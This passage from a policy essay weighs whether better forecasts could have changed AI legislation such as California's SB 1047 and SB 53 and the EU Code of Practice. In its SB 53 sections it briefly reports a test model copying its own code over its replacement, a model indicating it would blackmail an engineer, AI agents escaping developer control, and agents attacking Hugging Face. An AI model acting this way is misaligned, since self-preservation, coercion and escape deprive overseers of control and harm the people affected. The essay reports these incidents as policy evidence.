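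This is a problem for Manski's advice to report ranges, because an official may still treat the middle of the range as a fact. But people responded better to precision when the researchers gave them sample sizes instead of the equivalent confidence intervals. A forecasting team could tell a governor how many past cases its estimate is based on, which is probably easier to understand than the range alone.

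The most discouraging results come from American cities. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up on 73 randomized trials that 30 cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments test small changes to letters and emails. The cities later adopted a tested version in 27 percent of cases. They adopted 30 percent of the ideas with a clearly positive result and 25 percent of those with a zero or negative result, a difference that could easily be chance. Experts had expected 47 and 11 percent, respectively, according to a later summary by DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues (2024).

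City staff recalled the result correctly in 14 of the 15 cases where the researchers could check, so ignorance does not explain their choices. The most important factor was whether the city had already been sending that kind of letter or email. Cities adopted the tested version 67 percent of the time when they had, but only 12 percent of the time when the trial had created a new one, because most of them stopped sending it when the trial ended. Evidence may still have had some influence, since cities adopted 38 percent of the ideas in the top third by size of effect and 17 percent of those in the bottom third. With only 73 trials, the researchers could not tell whether that gap was real.

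### Good news and bad news

People may also judge evidence by whether they like it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. The experiments had mixed results on how common this is among officials. Vivalt and Coville's participants gave more weight to good news, while Hjort and colleagues found neither that pattern nor any sign that officials favored results that confirmed their views. Both experiments were about programs that hardly anyone opposes.

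Climate change is a closer comparison to AI risk, because people already hold strong opinions about it. The Living Library, a website that collects governance research, summarizes a study that gave people new scientific estimates of future warming. Those who firmly believed in man-made climate change revised their beliefs far more after unexpectedly bad news than after good news. Others revised theirs more after good news. The researchers concluded that varied evidence could push the two groups further apart.

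The same thing could happen with forecasts of AI disasters. Suppose a worried legislator puts the chance of one at 10 percent and a skeptic puts it at 2 percent. Both read a forecast of 20 percent and then one of 1 percent. If each moves halfway toward the forecast that supports her view and a tenth of the way toward the other, the worried legislator ends at 13.6 percent and the skeptic at 2.4 percent. The gap between them grows from 8 points to about 11. A single combined forecast would avoid this problem, but only if both accepted it.

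### Would a forecast have changed the veto?

Newsom seemed like an official a forecast could influence. He said in September 2024 that two leaders in the field had given him opposite advice, and in his veto message he asked for an analysis of AI's trajectory. He also cited work he approved of, including federal guidance on national security risks and his own agencies' studies of how AI could threaten California's critical infrastructure.

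The forecast most likely to help Newsom was an estimate of how many companies would leave California because of SB 1047, which he said he feared. A team could have made that estimate in 2024, but nobody could have told him with anything like 80 percent reliability whether the bill would prevent a catastrophe. In the invented example, if the governor learns that a failed law would lose only 2 points instead of 5, signing becomes worth 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 2, or 1 point. She should then sign, although she knows no more than before about whether the law will work. Traders on Manifold offered this sort of information when they put a 12 percent chance on AI organizations leaving and blaming the bill.

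However, that margin is only 1 point, so any greater political harm would still lead to a veto. Companies, investors and Nancy Pelosi opposed SB 1047, and a forecast that few companies would leave would not have made them support it. Newsom had also never said what result would satisfy him. After he received his experts' report, he signed a law that required no audits and set lower penalties than SB 1047.

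Better forecasts could also have made the veto easier to defend. In 2024, the forecasters with the best records expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 well below 1 percent. A governor who trusted them would have seen less urgency in SB 1047. More careful analysis in August 2024 might not have favored the bill's supporters, though some of them assumed it would.

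In the Brazilian experiment, the session raised the use of reminder letters by 10 percentage points. If a briefing had raised the chance that Newsom would sign SB 1047 by the same amount, it would have changed his decision roughly one time in ten. The effect would probably have been smaller for a bill with powerful opponents.

### Clauses that were easier to change

The EU drafters faced many smaller decisions, and some of them were close. Suppose a strict duty to use outside evaluators gains 4 points if there are enough evaluators and loses 4 points if there are not, and the drafters consider the two equally likely. A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time is then worth 0.4 points to them, because they start exactly at the point where they would change their minds. The same forecast was worth nothing to the governor, who started far from that point.

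The Code's drafters also risked less politically by following a forecast, because they could soften a clause in one draft and strengthen it in the next with hardly anyone outside the process noticing. They did act on predictions. For example, they deleted a rule about safety reports after participants warned that company lawyers would obstruct research. They accepted that warning without any evidence, so a proper forecast could have changed the outcome.

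The American cities could easily improve the wording of letters they were already sending, but a new letter needed staff and approval. Similarly, the Code's drafters were revising a text that would appear in any case, while Newsom was deciding whether a new law should exist at all. The comparison is only partial, because parking notices don't attract the lobbying that AI rules do.

Better forecasts could not have changed every clause of the Code. The drafters moved discrimination off the required list mainly because of how they read the AI Act. Copyright owners and AI developers disagreed mostly about who should bear the costs, which forecasts could not settle.

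SB 53 could also be amended, but its history is less encouraging. In September 2025, legislators were removing the duty to report cases in which AI agents escaped their developers' control without injuring anyone. A forecast of how often this would happen over the next year would have been useful. About a year later, California's attorney general counted 80 known incidents.

Legislators narrowed the clause despite having some warning of the danger. The September staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described one test in which a model due for replacement copied its own code over the new version, and another in which a model indicated that it would blackmail an engineer. These were laboratory results, so a numerical forecast of real escapes might have had more effect.

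### Reasons forecasts might not have mattered

Interests are the most obvious reason better forecasts might not have changed the decisions. A company that expects to pay for a rule will oppose it even if the rule is good for the public, and a politician who depends on that company may do the same. But people can also be wrong about their own interests. OpenAI asked California for stricter rules only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face. If the company had expected the attack a year earlier, it would have had a reason to ask then, unless it asked only to repair its reputation.

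Another reason is that lawmakers disagreed about values. Suppose a second governor has the same beliefs as the one in the example but thinks a successful law is worth 20 points instead of 10. Without a forecast, signing is worth 1.25 points to her, so she signs while the first governor vetoes. With the 80 percent forecast, both should sign after a prediction of success and veto after a prediction of failure. Differences in values matter most when the facts are uncertain, and a good enough forecast can make them irrelevant, but no forecast of the chance of an AI catastrophe is that good yet.

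Lawmakers might also not have trusted the forecasters. Nearly all the predictions about SB 1047 came from people who wanted it to pass or fail, and the expert group that Newsom appointed afterwards included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. Hjort and colleagues say researchers still need to study the credibility of different sources. They warn that officials might respond differently to think tanks or the media than to the well-known universities and respected association of municipalities that organized their session.

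One remedy is for both sides to choose the forecasters before anyone knows the answer. CalChamber and the bill's sponsors could each have named two, and the Legislative Analyst's Office, which already advises California's legislature, could have written the questions. This would probably help with questions about jobs and audit costs. It would help less with questions about catastrophe, because the worried and skeptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's study hardly changed their minds after eight weeks of debating AI risk.

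Forecasts often arrive too late. Legislators amended SB 53 on 5 September 2025, and the committee discussed it on 11 September. The staff noted that some organizations might not have had time to update their positions. A forecasting team would have had six days to write questions, collect estimates and report on the new text.

Many of the most useful questions don't depend on the final text, however, such as how many companies will train a model above the threshold, how many qualified auditors there are, and how soon AI agents will be able to break into a well-defended computer. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 almost eight months before the veto, which was long enough to answer all of these questions and adjust the estimates as the bill changed. The drafters of the Code had nine months. The late arrival of the final text is therefore a better explanation for why nobody had forecasts ready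 than a reason to think forecasts could not have mattered.

### Laws that need less prediction

If lawmakers cannot get reliable forecasts, they can write laws that depend less on them. A law can set a date for its own review, let someone adjust its thresholds, or require companies to report what happens so that lawmakers have better data for their next decision. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that lawmakers plan to change a threshold's numbers and to replace its metric if it stops working.

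SB 53 has some of these features. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider the rules of other governments and consult academics, companies and open-source developers. It may also suggest measures other than computing power, such as what a model can do. But it can only advise, and the legislature would have to pass a new law to change the threshold of 10^26 operations or the $500 million revenue limit.

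Newsom wrote in his veto message that "adaptability is critical." Yet SB 1047 would have let a state agency reset the compute thresholds every year, and an earlier version of SB 53 would have given a similar power to the attorney general. Newsom signed SB 53 without that power, so it is harder to adapt than the bill he vetoed. But companies gained some certainty, because no official can suddenly bring them under the law.

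The EU's AI Act is more flexible. Under Article 51, the European Commission can itself change the threshold of 10^25 operations, unless the European Parliament or the EU's governments object. Annex XIII lists other grounds for classifying a model as a systemic risk, including its test results, its training cost, and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold, and a company above the threshold can argue that its model does not pose a systemic risk. The Act still relies on predictions about which models will be dangerous, but it provides several ways to correct a wrong prediction.

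Incident reports are supposed to supply the data for such corrections. The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. Under SB 53, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, starting in 2027, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will combine the cases and leave out names, so a forecaster could learn how many incidents there were but perhaps not whether one careless company caused most of them. The definition of an incident is also narrow, so there may be few or none to count.

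The main objection to these laws is that nobody revises them. A review produces a report, but someone then has to find the votes to act on it, usually while newer problems compete for attention. The American cities are indirect evidence for this. They had clear results about cheap letters but usually didn't act on them. When the researchers asked city employees what would help, stronger evidence was near the bottom of the list, and the employees instead wanted their leaders to make the change a priority.

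In 2026, Newsom signed two California laws on AI evaluators and auditors within two months of the Hugging Face attack, so legislators do return to a subject after a frightening event. But a review clause is supposed to make them return without one, and SB 53's narrow reporting rule remained in place.

Lawmakers could get around this inertia by writing the later change into the original law. For example, SB 53 could have required audits only if companies' agents escaped from tests at least ten times in a year. Suppose an audit costs $2 million. An opponent who thinks there is a 5 percent chance of ten escapes would expect the clause to cost a company $100,000 in its first year, while a supporter who puts the chance at 60 percent would expect to get the audits. Both could accept the clause because they disagree about the future, and no later legislature would have to act.

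Such a clause gives a company that wants to avoid audits a reason not to notice the tenth escape. The count would therefore have to include reports from people outside the company, such as the victims. SB 53 already lets members of the public report incidents, but the Office of Emergency Services does not have to review those reports.
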